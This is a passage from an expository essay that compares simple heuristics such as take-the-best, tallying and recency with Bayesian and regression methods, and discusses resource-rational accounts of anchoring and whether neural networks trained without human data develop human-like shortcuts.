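| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Linear regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit known cases best of the three methods but predicted new ones worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences how take-the-best would compare with regression, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

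The margins are small, though, and the set-up helped the simple rules. The researchers had reduced numerical cues to yes or no, so a house's floor area became "large" or "small". When regression could use the full numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76%, according to *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, Collins's review of the book that contains the contest. Bayesian networks, a more elaborate method based on probabilities, beat take-the-best by three points. Only two of the datasets had more than 100 examples, and many had between 10 and 30.

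Take-the-best also did well against some machine-learning methods of the time. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison on city populations in which it matched or beat a small neural network and several other programs with small training samples, but lost with large ones. The test cases included the training cases, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

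### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain less-is-more effects by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias here means statistical bias, like that of a bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram heavy. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method usually has little bias because it can match almost any pattern, but high variance because it overfits, matching chance patterns in the sample it gets.

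Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to samples of 30 observations. Higher degrees fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple polynomial, of degree 4, was best at predicting other days. They then invented a town whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 can't match that pattern, so it is biased. It still predicted better than one of degree 10, which can match the pattern but has much higher variance.

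Take-the-best has low variance because it doesn't estimate how cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by changing only the order in which it uses cues. Their modified version recalculated each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues had left undecided, which takes more computation and should give a better order. On the city data, its accuracy instead fell to the level of the machine-learning programs. With few cities to learn from, most of the extra detail it picked up was due to chance.

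The simple order doesn't always predict best. Suppose four unrelated cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to only 7, so they can never outweigh the first, and take-the-best makes the same choices as a correctly weighted sum once it has the right order. But it has to learn that order from a sample. In an artificial environment of this type, the modified version learned more reliably and predicted better, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Tallying, according to early studies that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, does well when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are no more than about ten cases per cue.

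### Does ignoring information help?

These contests compare methods that ignore certain information with methods that give it full weight. A learner can also give it partial weight.

Suppose a learner wants to estimate how much weight a cue deserves. Across many similar problems, the true weight is normally distributed with mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, so it usually lies between 0.4 and 1.2. Each observation equals the true weight plus random noise with variance 1. If the learner ignores the observations and always guesses 0.8, its expected squared error is 0.04. If it relies only on the average of *n* observations, its expected squared error is 1/*n*.

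Bayes' rule combines the two. What the learner assumes before seeing any data is called the prior, and here it is worth as much as 25 observations, since 1/0.04 = 25. The best estimate is therefore

(25 × 0.8 + *n* × average of the observations) ÷ (25 + *n*),

which has an expected squared error of 1/(25 + *n*).

| Method | Error with 10 observations | Error with 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
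| Use the data alone | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Combine them by Bayes' rule | 0.029 | 0.008 |

The fixed guess predicts better than the data with 10 observations, which is a less-is-more effect, but worse with 100. Combining the two predicts better than either alone in both cases. The combination gives the data 29% of the weight with 10 observations and 80% with 100, so the learner never has to choose between ignoring the data and trusting them completely.

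Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of this kind of combination, with a prior so strong that it overrides part of the data. To get tallying, they started with a regression in which the direction of each cue is fixed in advance, and added a prior that all the weights are close to zero. Strengthening this prior shrinks the weights and also makes them more equal, and only their relative sizes matter when comparing two options. At infinite strength, the weights are all equal and the data no longer affect them, which is tallying. To get take-the-best, they used a prior that leaves each cue's own validity unchanged but suppresses the overlap between cues. At infinite strength, if the strongest cue is then used to choose, the method makes the same choices as take-the-best.

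They then tried priors of many strengths on the 20 datasets from the original contest. When ordinary regression learned from only 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat it on 11 datasets and take-the-best beat it on 18. These less-is-more effects were real, but a prior of intermediate strength beat tallying on all 20 datasets and usually beat take-the-best as well. More data could also reverse the result. For house prices, take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 comparisons but lost when both learned from 100.

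The simulations also suggest why regression does badly with little data. When Parpart and colleagues gave regression the direction of each cue, it beat tallying at every sample size. Much of tallying's advantage seems to come from regression getting directions wrong, for example by estimating from a few unusual houses that extra bedrooms lower a house's price. Anyone who knows something about houses can prevent that mistake by specifying the direction, without discarding the rest of the data.

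This conflicts with Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that, where a less-is-more effect holds, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". Their claim holds if the only alternative to tallying is ordinary regression on ten cases, but not if the learner can choose a method between the two, as a capable machine could.

However, Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength from accuracy on the test cases. A real learner has to set the strength before seeing those cases, perhaps by testing different strengths on held-back data, and with only ten cases it has little to hold back. The guarantee that more information helps also depends on having the right prior.

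### What if the world changes?

Defenders of heuristics would likely reply that nobody knows the right prior when the world is changing. Gigerenzer expects complex methods to do well in stable situations, such as chess or face recognition, and simple rules to do well in uncertain ones, where the future can differ from the past in ways nobody foresees. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, calls this the unstable-world principle.

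Not knowing the prior doesn't by itself favour simple rules. Suppose that in the worked example the average true weight rises from 0.8 to 1.8 and the learner doesn't notice. With 10 observations, the combined estimate has an expected error of about 0.54, compared with 0.10 from using the data alone. The fixed guess does worst, with an error of 1.04, because it relies entirely on the wrong assumption about the average. The reply works only if the simple rule depends on an assumption that remains true after the change.

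Katsikopoulos and colleagues give flu forecasting as an example. Google Flu Trends estimated the share of American doctor visits due to flu-like illness. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to several years of official figures. The service missed the 2009 swine flu, which spread in the summer, when flu had previously been rare. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015 after two more revisions.

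Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends, a model built from millions of searches, with a recency rule that uses a single data point. The rule predicts that this week's flu figure will equal the latest official one, usually from the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, the recency rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, while Google Flu Trends was wrong by 0.38.

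The recency rule adapts quickly. If flu visits jump from 2% to 5% and stay there, it makes one large error and is right the following week. A forecaster who relies on a long-run average makes predictions that are too low for months. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), cite a mathematical analysis of this kind of unnoticed jump. In the period after the jump, the recency rule is unbiased on average, while the method that was optimal before the jump is biased.

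The recency rule works because flu levels usually change little from one week to the next. Simplicity alone doesn't explain its success. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried an equally simple rule, using the figure from the same week a year earlier, and its average error was 0.73. If a quantity moves in unpredictable steps and the latest figure is exact, that figure is the best possible forecast, and a Bayesian who believed both conditions held would use the recency rule too.

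A regression that used the same single figure was about as accurate as the recency rule. When the researchers repeated the test with the figures available at the time, before later corrections, the regression did slightly better, with an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.27 for the recency rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. So the comparison mostly shows that Google should have used the latest official figures, and is much weaker evidence on whether forecasters should ignore everything else.

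Two other studies found that the search data were worth keeping. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that combining Google's estimates with slightly old official figures worked substantially better than using either alone. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of official figures and Google estimates. This reduced the squared error of Google's estimates by 44% overall, and by 80% in the winter of 2012–13, when the service had failed most badly. The corrected estimates were also closer to the final figures than the government's first report for the same week, which came out six days later. The study didn't test the recency rule itself, but its result is hard to explain if the searches contained nothing useful.

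Later flu models use the same approach. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (Ning, Hussain and Wang, 2024) combines recent official figures with 161 search terms, using a penalty that shrinks the terms' weights and removes many terms. It refits the model each week to the last two years of data, so old search habits stop affecting the predictions. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods.

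Flu is also only one case, and Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that Katsikopoulos and colleagues drew broad conclusions from a single series of numbers. They say that complex models often struggle on short, noisy series but can do better when they learn from many series at once, such as flu figures from different regions. Leading entries in a forecasting competition with 100,000 series used this approach, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that it deserves systematic testing. Ben Taieb and Taylor also recommend combining the forecasts of several models, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues doubt that this can deal with sudden changes that nobody expected. Gigerenzer goes further in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, arguing that bigger algorithms have the same problem if they use the past to predict an uncertain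 future. This is true, but the recency rule also uses the past, on the assumption that last week is a better guide than last year.

### What very large neural networks change

Modern neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Ben Taieb and Taylor note that the classical trade-off between bias and variance can't explain this. The trade-off suggests that a model with far more adjustable numbers than data points should predict terribly. For example, a polynomial of degree 29 can pass through all 30 temperature readings, but it usually swings wildly between them.

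Researchers call one version of the effect double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the classical account predicts. The error tends to be highest when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. If the model keeps growing, the error can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

This is possible because a very large model can fit the same data in infinitely many ways, and training favors some of them over others. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its only training example requires *a* + *b* = 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do 100 and −98. Training usually starts near zero and repeatedly makes the small change that reduces the error fastest. In this example, that change raises both weights equally, so training ends at 1 and 1. If the prediction for a new case is *a* − *b*, weights of 1 and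 1 give 0, while 100 and −98 give 198.

Training favours small weights because of where the weights start and how training changes them, even though nobody specified that preference. This effect works much like a prior. The same argument holds for larger models that only add up weighted inputs. It is harder to work out which solutions training favours in deep neural networks, but they still have an inductive bias, even if their designers never wrote one down. They predict well only where that bias suits the problem.

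Double descent therefore weakens the argument that a mind must use simple rules to avoid overfitting. It doesn't resolve Gigerenzer's worry about changing worlds, because it concerns new cases of the same kind as the training data. A network trained on years of winter flu data could still miss a summer epidemic.

### What should a capable learner keep?

A learner with plenty of data and computation should keep the assumption that makes a heuristic work but stop discarding information. It can keep tallying's assumption that cues point in sensible directions and that their weights don't differ wildly. It can follow take-the-best by giving little weight to apparent overlaps between cues until it has enough data to confirm them. It can also keep the recency rule's assumption that recent figures matter most when things are changing, while still checking older figures for lasting patterns. It should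 rely on these assumptions less as data accumulate.

The recognition heuristic can let people who know less predict better. When people recognise only one of two cities, they tend to guess that it is larger, and they are often right because large cities are talked about more. Suppose this guess is right 80% of the time, and people who recognise both cities choose correctly 60% of the time. Someone who recognises half of 100 cities, and guesses when neither name is familiar, will get about 68% of all pairs right. Someone who recognises all 100 will get only 60%, because they can no longer use the rule. But the extra knowledge is harmful only if they treat all familiar names alike. A machine that has read about every city could count how often each one is mentioned, which also assumes that large cities are talked about more but uses more information.

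With little data, such a learner would still behave much like someone using a heuristic. After ten observations in the worked example, its estimate is mostly the prior. It might also ignore information that would make its answer more accurate, because using that information would take too much time or computing power.

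## Which biases come from limited time and computation?

Expected utility theory and Bayes' rule treat thinking as free. Resource rationality puts a price on it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a decision as the one with the highest value of

expected payoff of the decision − expected cost of the thinking,

counting only strategies that the mind in question can carry out. Suppose a buyer can compare ten phones carefully in two hours, and that this finds a phone worth $20 more to them, on average, than a quick look would. If they value their time at $15 an hour, the comparison costs $30 and isn't worth it. If they are choosing a model for 100 employees, the same two hours gain $2,000. The price of thinking is an opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the buyer could have done with the time and attention.

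The idea came from AI research. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a perfectly rational agent, which takes the best action in every situation, with a bounded-optimal one, which runs the best program its hardware can run. Perfect rationality may be unachievable, but some program the hardware can run must be at least as good as all the others. That program will still make errors, and errors that are consistently in the same direction count as cognitive biases by the usual standards.

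People don't have to solve the equation before each decision, which would itself take thinking. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people have ready-made rules that come mostly from evolution, childhood development and learning.

Probability matching, such as guessing red 70% of the time when a light is red 70% of the time, may be one of these rules. Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues, who assumed that people predict by imagining outcomes. Someone who imagines the light once and guesses that colour will guess red 70% of the time. Imagining it three times and going with the majority raises accuracy only from 58% to about 61%, so if guessing is quick, imagining it once can be the best use of time. The calculation also predicts that people will guess red more often when more is at stake, and some experiments have found this. But always guessing red requires no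 imagining, so the explanation works only if people don't think of that strategy, and saving effort can't explain why they wouldn't.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Anchoring may be one bias that comes from limited time. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the number and adjust too little. Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that stopping short can be the best use of time, because each adjustment improves the estimate less than the one before.

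A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. An estimate starts 100 units from the truth, and each step of thinking removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after *n* steps the gap is

100 × 0.9ⁿ.

Suppose each step carries the same penalty as one unit of error. Since a step removes a tenth of the gap, another step is worthwhile only while the gap is more than 10, so the best stopping point is after 22 steps, when the gap is about 10. If the penalty per step is ten times smaller, it is best to continue until the gap is about 1, which takes 44 steps. The bias shrinks in proportion to the penalty, but reaches zero only if steps carry no penalty and their number is unlimited.

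Real thinkers don't know how far their starting point is from the answer, since knowing that would almost give them the answer. Lieder and colleagues' model therefore sets the number of steps in advance to suit typical problems. Someone who takes 22 steps from a starting point 200 units away ends up about 20 units off, twice as far as before. This fits the results of an experiment with business students. A researcher added 400 to the last three digits of each student's phone number, asked whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, and then asked for the actual year. The true answer is 451, but average estimates rose steadily with the number the students had been given.

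The full model replaces the fixed tenth with a random search. A person has a rough sense of how plausible each value is, and at each step considers a small random change to their estimate. They accept the change if the new value is more plausible, and sometimes even if it is less plausible. Statisticians run the same procedure on computers and usually throw away the early results, called the burn-in, because they still depend on the starting point. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, had already proposed that people show anchoring because they answer during the burn-in, when the gain in accuracy from continuing would not be worth the extra time.

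In one set of questions, the gap between people's estimates after a low anchor and after a high one was about 48% of the gap between the anchors. In the fitted model, it was 53% after 29 steps. The model may also explain why paying people for accuracy often fails to reduce anchoring. If someone has little idea of the answer, neighbouring values look equally plausible, so the search moves among them without getting much closer to the answer, and extra steps take time but achieve little. Consistent with this, payment helps more when experimenters tell people which way to adjust.

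The Nairobi students thought for longer when the stakes were high but hardly improved. That also fits this account, but we would expect the same result if anchoring had nothing to do with saving effort, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

Early stopping explains why people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment adjust too little, but not why they start from a random number. Lieder and colleagues suggest that starting from a number someone mentions is a reasonable habit because in ordinary conversation such numbers are usually relevant. A machine that always started from its own best guess could stop just as early without the wheel affecting its answer. Anchoring in a language model would therefore not be enough to show that the model was short of computation.

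### Deciding how to decide

A thinker can choose what to think about next as well as when to stop, and the best next thought depends on what the earlier ones turned up. Computer scientists describe problems like this as Markov decision processes, in which each action brings a reward or a penalty and leads to a new state, and the next action depends only on that state. In a meta-level Markov decision process, the state is what the thinker currently believes. The actions are pieces of thinking, each with a penalty, plus one action that ends the thinking and makes the choice. A heuristic is then a rule that uses the thinker's current beliefs to pick the next piece of thinking or to stop.

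In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used this approach to work out the best heuristics for a gambling task and compare them with what people did. Participants chose among six gambles. A draw from a bin of 100 coloured balls would decide which of four outcomes occurred, and participants could see how likely each outcome was. The 24 payoffs, one for each gamble under each outcome, were hidden. Before choosing, participants could reveal as many payoffs as they liked, paying a fee for each.

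A short calculation shows how the fee shapes the strategy. Suppose one outcome has an 80% chance, and payoffs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 75 points, as in the low-stakes version. Before any clicks, every gamble is worth 0 on average. Revealing one gamble's payoff for the likely outcome is worth

0.8 × 75 × 0.4 = 24 points,

because the player can take that gamble if the payoff is good and a different one if it is bad. (The 0.4 is the average of a standard normal variable when negative values count as zero.) For an outcome with a 10% chance, the same calculation gives only 3 points. A player who pays 8 points per click should therefore start with the likely outcome.

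Now suppose the first click reveals a payoff of 100, which makes that gamble worth 80. Revealing a second gamble's payoff for the same outcome is now worth about 2.5 points, since it matters only if that payoff is above 100. The player should stop if clicks cost 4 points, but keep clicking if they cost 1.

These sums count only the value of the next click, but a click may also be useful in combination with later ones. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that combined the one-click value with estimates of what fuller information would be worth. For each version of the task, the algorithm tried 500 ways of weighting these values and tested each on 10,000 simulated choices. Without using any data about people, it found four main strategies, including two that psychologists had not described before.

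| Strategy | Payoffs revealed | When the model favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighted calculation | Nearly all of them | Clicks are free |
| Take-the-best | Every gamble's payoff for the likeliest outcome | One outcome is much likelier than the others |
| Take-the-best with early stopping (new) | The same payoffs, one at a time, until one is good enough | Clicks are expensive or stakes are low |
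| Take-the-best with a second look (new) | Some or all of the same payoffs, then the second-likeliest outcome for the most promising gambles | Stakes are high, or outcomes are similarly likely |

The experiment had 2,368 participants, who each made 20 choices in one of 50 conditions. The conditions combined two levels of stakes, five degrees of difference between the outcomes' probabilities, and fees of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per click. As the fee falls from 8 points to 1, the model stops early less often and uses plain take-the-best and the second look more. When clicks are free, it usually does the full calculation. People's strategies shifted in the same direction. They used the full calculation mostly when clicks were free, but even then they often used the second look instead.

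Three of the four strategies can lead to bias because they neglect unlikely outcomes. Someone who uses take-the-best will sometimes choose a gamble with a small chance of a very bad result because they didn't check for one. Whether they check depends on the price of checking, as we would expect if limited resources cause the neglect.

People still fell well short of the model. They made 3.8 fewer clicks on average and earned only 57.1% as many points. Krueger and colleagues divided the missing points among four causes:

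- Using the wrong strategy for the situation accounted for 63.0%. More than half of this came from choosing a gamble at random when some clicks would have been worthwhile.
- Costs missing from the model, such as the effort of clicking and reading, may account for 23.0%.
- Carrying out the right strategy badly accounted for 7.2%.
- Failing to pick the best gamble given the payoffs already revealed accounted for 6.8%.

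The 23.0% is the least certain of these figures. The researchers added a hidden cost to each click and adjusted it until the model clicked as little as people did, so they assumed that people had a good reason for not clicking more. People may instead collect too little information. The researchers repeat in the abstract of the published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), that people's choice of strategy falls short, but they leave out the point about too little information.

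### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

That hidden effort illustrates the main objection to resource rationality. Nobody can directly observe how much effort a thought takes, so a researcher who chooses a value for it after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, the researcher can explain why people stopped thinking early by assuming that thinking took a lot of effort, and can lower that assumption if people went on for a long time.

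Lieder and colleagues' work on anchoring is open to this criticism. In one experiment they modelled, people who had to remember an eight-letter string adjusted their estimates by 72% of the distance to the right answer, compared with 101% for people who didn't. The researchers fitted the penalty for each step of thinking separately for each group, and got 4.58% of the penalty for error for people remembering the letters and 0.003% for the others. The model then matched the results closely, but nothing apart from those results suggests that remembering eight letters makes the penalty for a step 1,500 times as large.

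Lieder and Griffiths build this freedom into their method, whose last step is to revise the assumed limits if the predictions fail. They defend resource rationality as a way to generate precise models rather than as a judgment of how rational people are, and write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

A better reply is to set the penalties for time and error before collecting the data. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict when a commuter would catch a bus. Depending on the round, participants faced a penalty of 30 points per second, a penalty of 10 points per unit of error, both penalties or neither. They moved 58% of the way from their starting guess to the true time when only errors were penalised, and 20% of the way when only time was penalised. In a second experiment,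 which supplied the starting guess, the figures were 44% and about 25%.

The differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages. Bus delays are partly random, so even perfect reasoning wouldn't have taken people all the way to the true time. The samples were also small, with 24 people left in the first experiment after exclusions and 43 in the second. And because each penalty was either on or off, the results can't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

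Researchers can also measure a limit independently. Da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto compared time pressure with people's own processing speed and found that the two had similar effects on how much risk people took, as one would expect if both restrict how much a person can think before choosing. But measurement isn't always this straightforward, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard even to define how demanding a choice is.

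Fixing the costs in advance makes it possible to prove the theory wrong, and the results partly contradict it. Krueger and colleagues' participants clicked too little. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather too much information before answering when they judge which way most of a group of dots is moving. People came closer to the ideal in planning tasks, achieving about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent. So people seem to respond to the cost of thinking in roughly the right direction, but they fall some way short of making the best use of their limited time and computation.

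The objection is weaker for computers, because engineers can count and time their operations. But these measurements are enough to predict a machine's shortcuts only if training or design has led it to use its time and computation well.

### Why these biases might fade in machines

Griffiths attributes much of what is distinctive about human thinking to limits of time, computation and communication that need not apply to machines. The Go program AlphaGo trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play, and developers can give a machine more processors when a problem requires them.

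Griffiths's main example is subgoals. People break a long task into stages because planning all the way to the end takes too much computation. This can mislead them, since the quickest way to finish one stage may make the next one harder. A machine with enough computation can plan to the final goal without stages. Go experts have described some moves by AI systems as alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. According to Griffiths, these systems choose a move because it gives a small expected advantage many turns later, whether or not it achieves anything a person would call a goal.

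Communication matters because each person has to learn from scratch, with help from language and teaching, while a machine can pass on everything it has learned. A calculation that takes too much computation to justify for one decision may therefore be worth doing once and storing for millions of later ones. Copies of a machine could also reduce anchoring by starting from different numbers and averaging their answers. If some start too high and others too low, much of the bias cancels out, even if every copy stops adjusting early.

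In the simplified anchoring example, if each step took a thousandth of the time, the gap would shrink from about 10 to about 0.01, which for practical purposes eliminates the bias. Omohundro's and Sotala's prediction looks right when a problem stays the same and computation gets faster.

### Why they might persist

Some problems are too large for any computer to solve exactly. Lieder and colleagues point out that the work needed for exact logical or probabilistic reasoning grows exponentially with the number of facts involved, as it did with the facts about Linda. If a computer checks every combination, making it a million times faster lets it handle only about 20 more yes-or-no facts in the same time, and a single everyday situation may involve hundreds. Planning has the same difficulty. Finding the best chess move by brute force would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations.

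Computer scientists call such problems intractable in general, though some cases are easy. If each fact depends directly on only a few others, a program can often use this structure to find the exact answer quickly. But a machine that has to handle any problem it meets can't count on this structure, and will need approximations for the hard cases.

People also tend to give more capable machines harder problems. Suppose that in the anchoring example each step takes a tenth as much time or computation, but on the new problem each step removes only a hundredth of the gap instead of a tenth. The best point to stop is now after 230 steps, when the gap is about 10. The machine takes ten times as many steps as before and ends up with the same bias.

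Computation also costs money, and AI systems sometimes have to respond in limited time. Griffiths mentions driving and healthcare as examples. Even a faster machine may have reason to limit how long it thinks about one question. If it could use each second for something more valuable than before, it gives up more by spending that second on the question.

Deciding how to use computation itself takes computation. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe programs that automatically choose a machine-learning method for a new dataset. The only sure way to find out how well a method works is to train and test it, which takes too much computation to do for every method. One program, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that did well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, has to determine when to stop looking for new methods and re-examine the best ones so far. Engineers designed these shortcuts. Hüllermeier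 and colleagues doubt that existing programs make the best use of their time.

This implies that capable machines will keep using shortcuts, but their shortcuts may not resemble ours. The best shortcut depends on which operations take the least time, and a computer can multiply thousands of numbers in the time a person takes to read one. Krueger and colleagues' algorithm arrived at human-like strategies because it had to do the same task as people, revealing payoffs one at a time and paying for each. A machine that could read all 24 payoffs at once for free would have no reason to use take-the-best.

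## Do machines trained without human examples rediscover human shortcuts?

A neural network that learns by trial and error, without human text or demonstrations, has no human biases to copy. If it still develops a shortcut that people use, it has rediscovered that shortcut. Krueger's algorithm for risky choices came close to such a test, but its designers had already decided which quantities it would weigh, whereas neural networks start with much less built in.

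### Catching a ball

Gigerenzer's outfielder keeps the angle of gaze constant instead of calculating where the ball will land. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Belousov, Neumann and colleagues worked out how a fielder who did the full calculation would run. They specified the simulated fielder's physical limits and goal, and a program calculated the best run without any training.

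The fielder saw the ball most clearly at the centre of its gaze, reacted after a short delay, and ran more slowly backwards than forwards. Its running ability was based on Usain Bolt's sprint data. It aimed to be where the ball came down, with as little uncertainty and effort as possible. At each moment the program planned the rest of the run, carried out the first step, and used what the fielder could now see to plan again.

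The researchers first recreated an experiment with people, in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the fielder started about six metres from the landing point. The calculated run showed all four patterns that psychologists had found in human fielders, with about the same precision. For example, the tangent of the fielder's upward viewing angle rose at a steady rate, and the direction from fielder to ball stayed constant to within five degrees.

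Some algebra shows why such a pattern is weak evidence about what a fielder computes. Ignore air resistance and the fielder's own height. If the ball is in the air for *T* seconds, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the fielder runs in a straight line at constant speed and arrives exactly when the ball does. The horizontal distance between them then shrinks steadily to zero, so it equals *c*(*T* − *t*) for some constant *c*. The tangent of the viewing angle is height divided by distance:

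½*gt*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *c*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* ÷ 2*c*.

This rises at a steady rate for anyone who arrives on time in this way, including someone who calculated the landing point before taking a step.

Belousov and colleagues also tested harder catches, where the ball went over the fielder's head and landed too far away to reach by running backwards. The best plan was to turn away, sprint towards the predicted landing point, and look back when close to it. None of the four patterns held, even in the final moments when the fielder was watching the ball again. Good outfielders can also turn their backs on the ball and run to where it will land, so they can't rely on the gaze rule alone.

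Belousov and colleagues conclude that an apparently simple rule of thumb is the optimal solution to a hard problem. But people may use the gaze rule for ordinary catches because it leads to almost the same run with much less calculation. The simulation shows that the rule works well when the fielder can keep watching the ball. It can't show whether human fielders follow the rule or plan the run, and it doesn't show that a learner would find either method.

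In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) trained a simulated robot to catch a ball. The robot moved along a line and learned from camera images by reinforcement learning. They trained one version in the usual way and a second with an added penalty on the amount of information about the scene that reached its controls. The table gives the average distance between the robot and the ball when the ball landed.

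| Camera images | Usual training | Training with an information penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Moderate added noise | 0.46 m | 0.20 m |
| Heavy added noise | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |

The gaze rule inspired this work, but Pacelli and Majumdar didn't show that their robot used it. In a simpler task, they could see what the penalised network had learned. A robot had to stop three metres from a wall, with a pit of lava two metres further on. The ordinary network drove straight to the target. The penalised network always backed into the wall first and then drove to the target, much as a person in a dark room might feel for the wall. Because the penalised network hardly needed its sensors, it did almost as well when they became very unreliable, while the ordinary network often drove into the lava.

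This is the kind of less-is-more effect Gigerenzer expects in a changing world. But in both tasks the shortcut did slightly worse under the training conditions, so training for reward alone favoured the network that used more information. The shortcut appeared only because the researchers added a penalty.

### One cue, equal weights or a weighted sum

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues investigated when a network would develop rules like take-the-best and tallying on its own. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it acquires its own way of learning a new one.

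Each task had ten rounds. In each round, the network was given two options described by four numerical cues, predicted which was better, and then received the correct answer. The true weights of the cues stayed the same within a task but changed between tasks, so the network had to learn them again for each task. It did this by updating an estimate of the four weights, which it used to compute a weighted sum of the cues. Training rewarded correct predictions and used no human choices.

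The researchers also penalised complexity. Training minimised

prediction error + *β* × description length,

where description length is the number of bits needed to store the network. A larger *β* forces the network to be simpler. This limit differs from a charge for each second of thinking, because it applies to the whole learning procedure and not to any one decision.

The network's strategy depended on what was guaranteed about the cues in its task. In one version, the cues always appeared in order of importance. In another, a higher value on any cue always counted in an option's favour. In a third, neither was guaranteed. Binz and colleagues then gave people the same problems, presented as sports contests between aliens so that nobody could rely on knowledge of real cues.

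| Known in advance | Constrained network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | Relied almost entirely on the top cue | One-cue rule described 23 of 28 best |
| Direction of every cue | Gave the cues nearly equal weights | Equal weights described all 24 best |
| Neither | Used weighted combinations | The constrained network described 22 of 27 best |

People could see every cue without paying or waiting, so they can't have ignored some cues to avoid a fee or a delay. In all three experiments, people whose choices matched a simpler network also tended to answer faster, which gives some independent support to the idea that *β* measures a real difference in how much thinking people do.

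The result without the penalty matters most for predicting how machines will behave. With *β* set to zero, the network leaned towards one cue or equal weights while it had few observations, then moved to more complicated weightings over later rounds. Experience of the environment was therefore not enough to make the network keep using a heuristic, and its capacity also had to be limited. This agrees with Parpart's finding that simple rules act like very strong assumptions, which a learner should relax as data accumulate.

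The results call for caution for three reasons. The network always produced a set of weights, and one-cue rules and equal weights are special cases of such a set, so it could select a known heuristic but couldn't produce one of a different form. The statistical "ideal" learner that the researchers compared with people ignored the hints about order and direction, which made it a weaker benchmark. In the third experiment, people saw only two cues because many had performed close to chance with four.

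Binz and Schulz (2022) applied the same idea to exploration in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*. A player with two unfamiliar slot machines has to decide how often to try the one that looks worse, in case it is better than it seems. The researchers trained networks to maximise winnings and limited the number of bits each could use. The smallest networks chose rather randomly, with a slight preference for the machine that had paid more. In larger networks, choices also depended on the uncertainty about each machine. The networks described the behaviour of 32 of 44 people better than any of the several standard formulas tested.

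They also tested the networks on the Iowa Gambling Task, which has two options that pay 100 points at a time but lose 25 on average, and two that pay 50 and gain 25 on average. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain keep choosing the losing options. Networks with fewer bits did so more often than networks with many, so in this task limited capacity produced a human error that more capacity reduced.

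### Why a network might neglect base rates

People often give too little weight to base rates, as the Harvard doctors and students did with the rare disease. In other experiments they do the opposite and give too little weight to new evidence, an error psychologists call conservatism. A theory that people can't apply Bayes' rule doesn't explain why the mistake changes direction.

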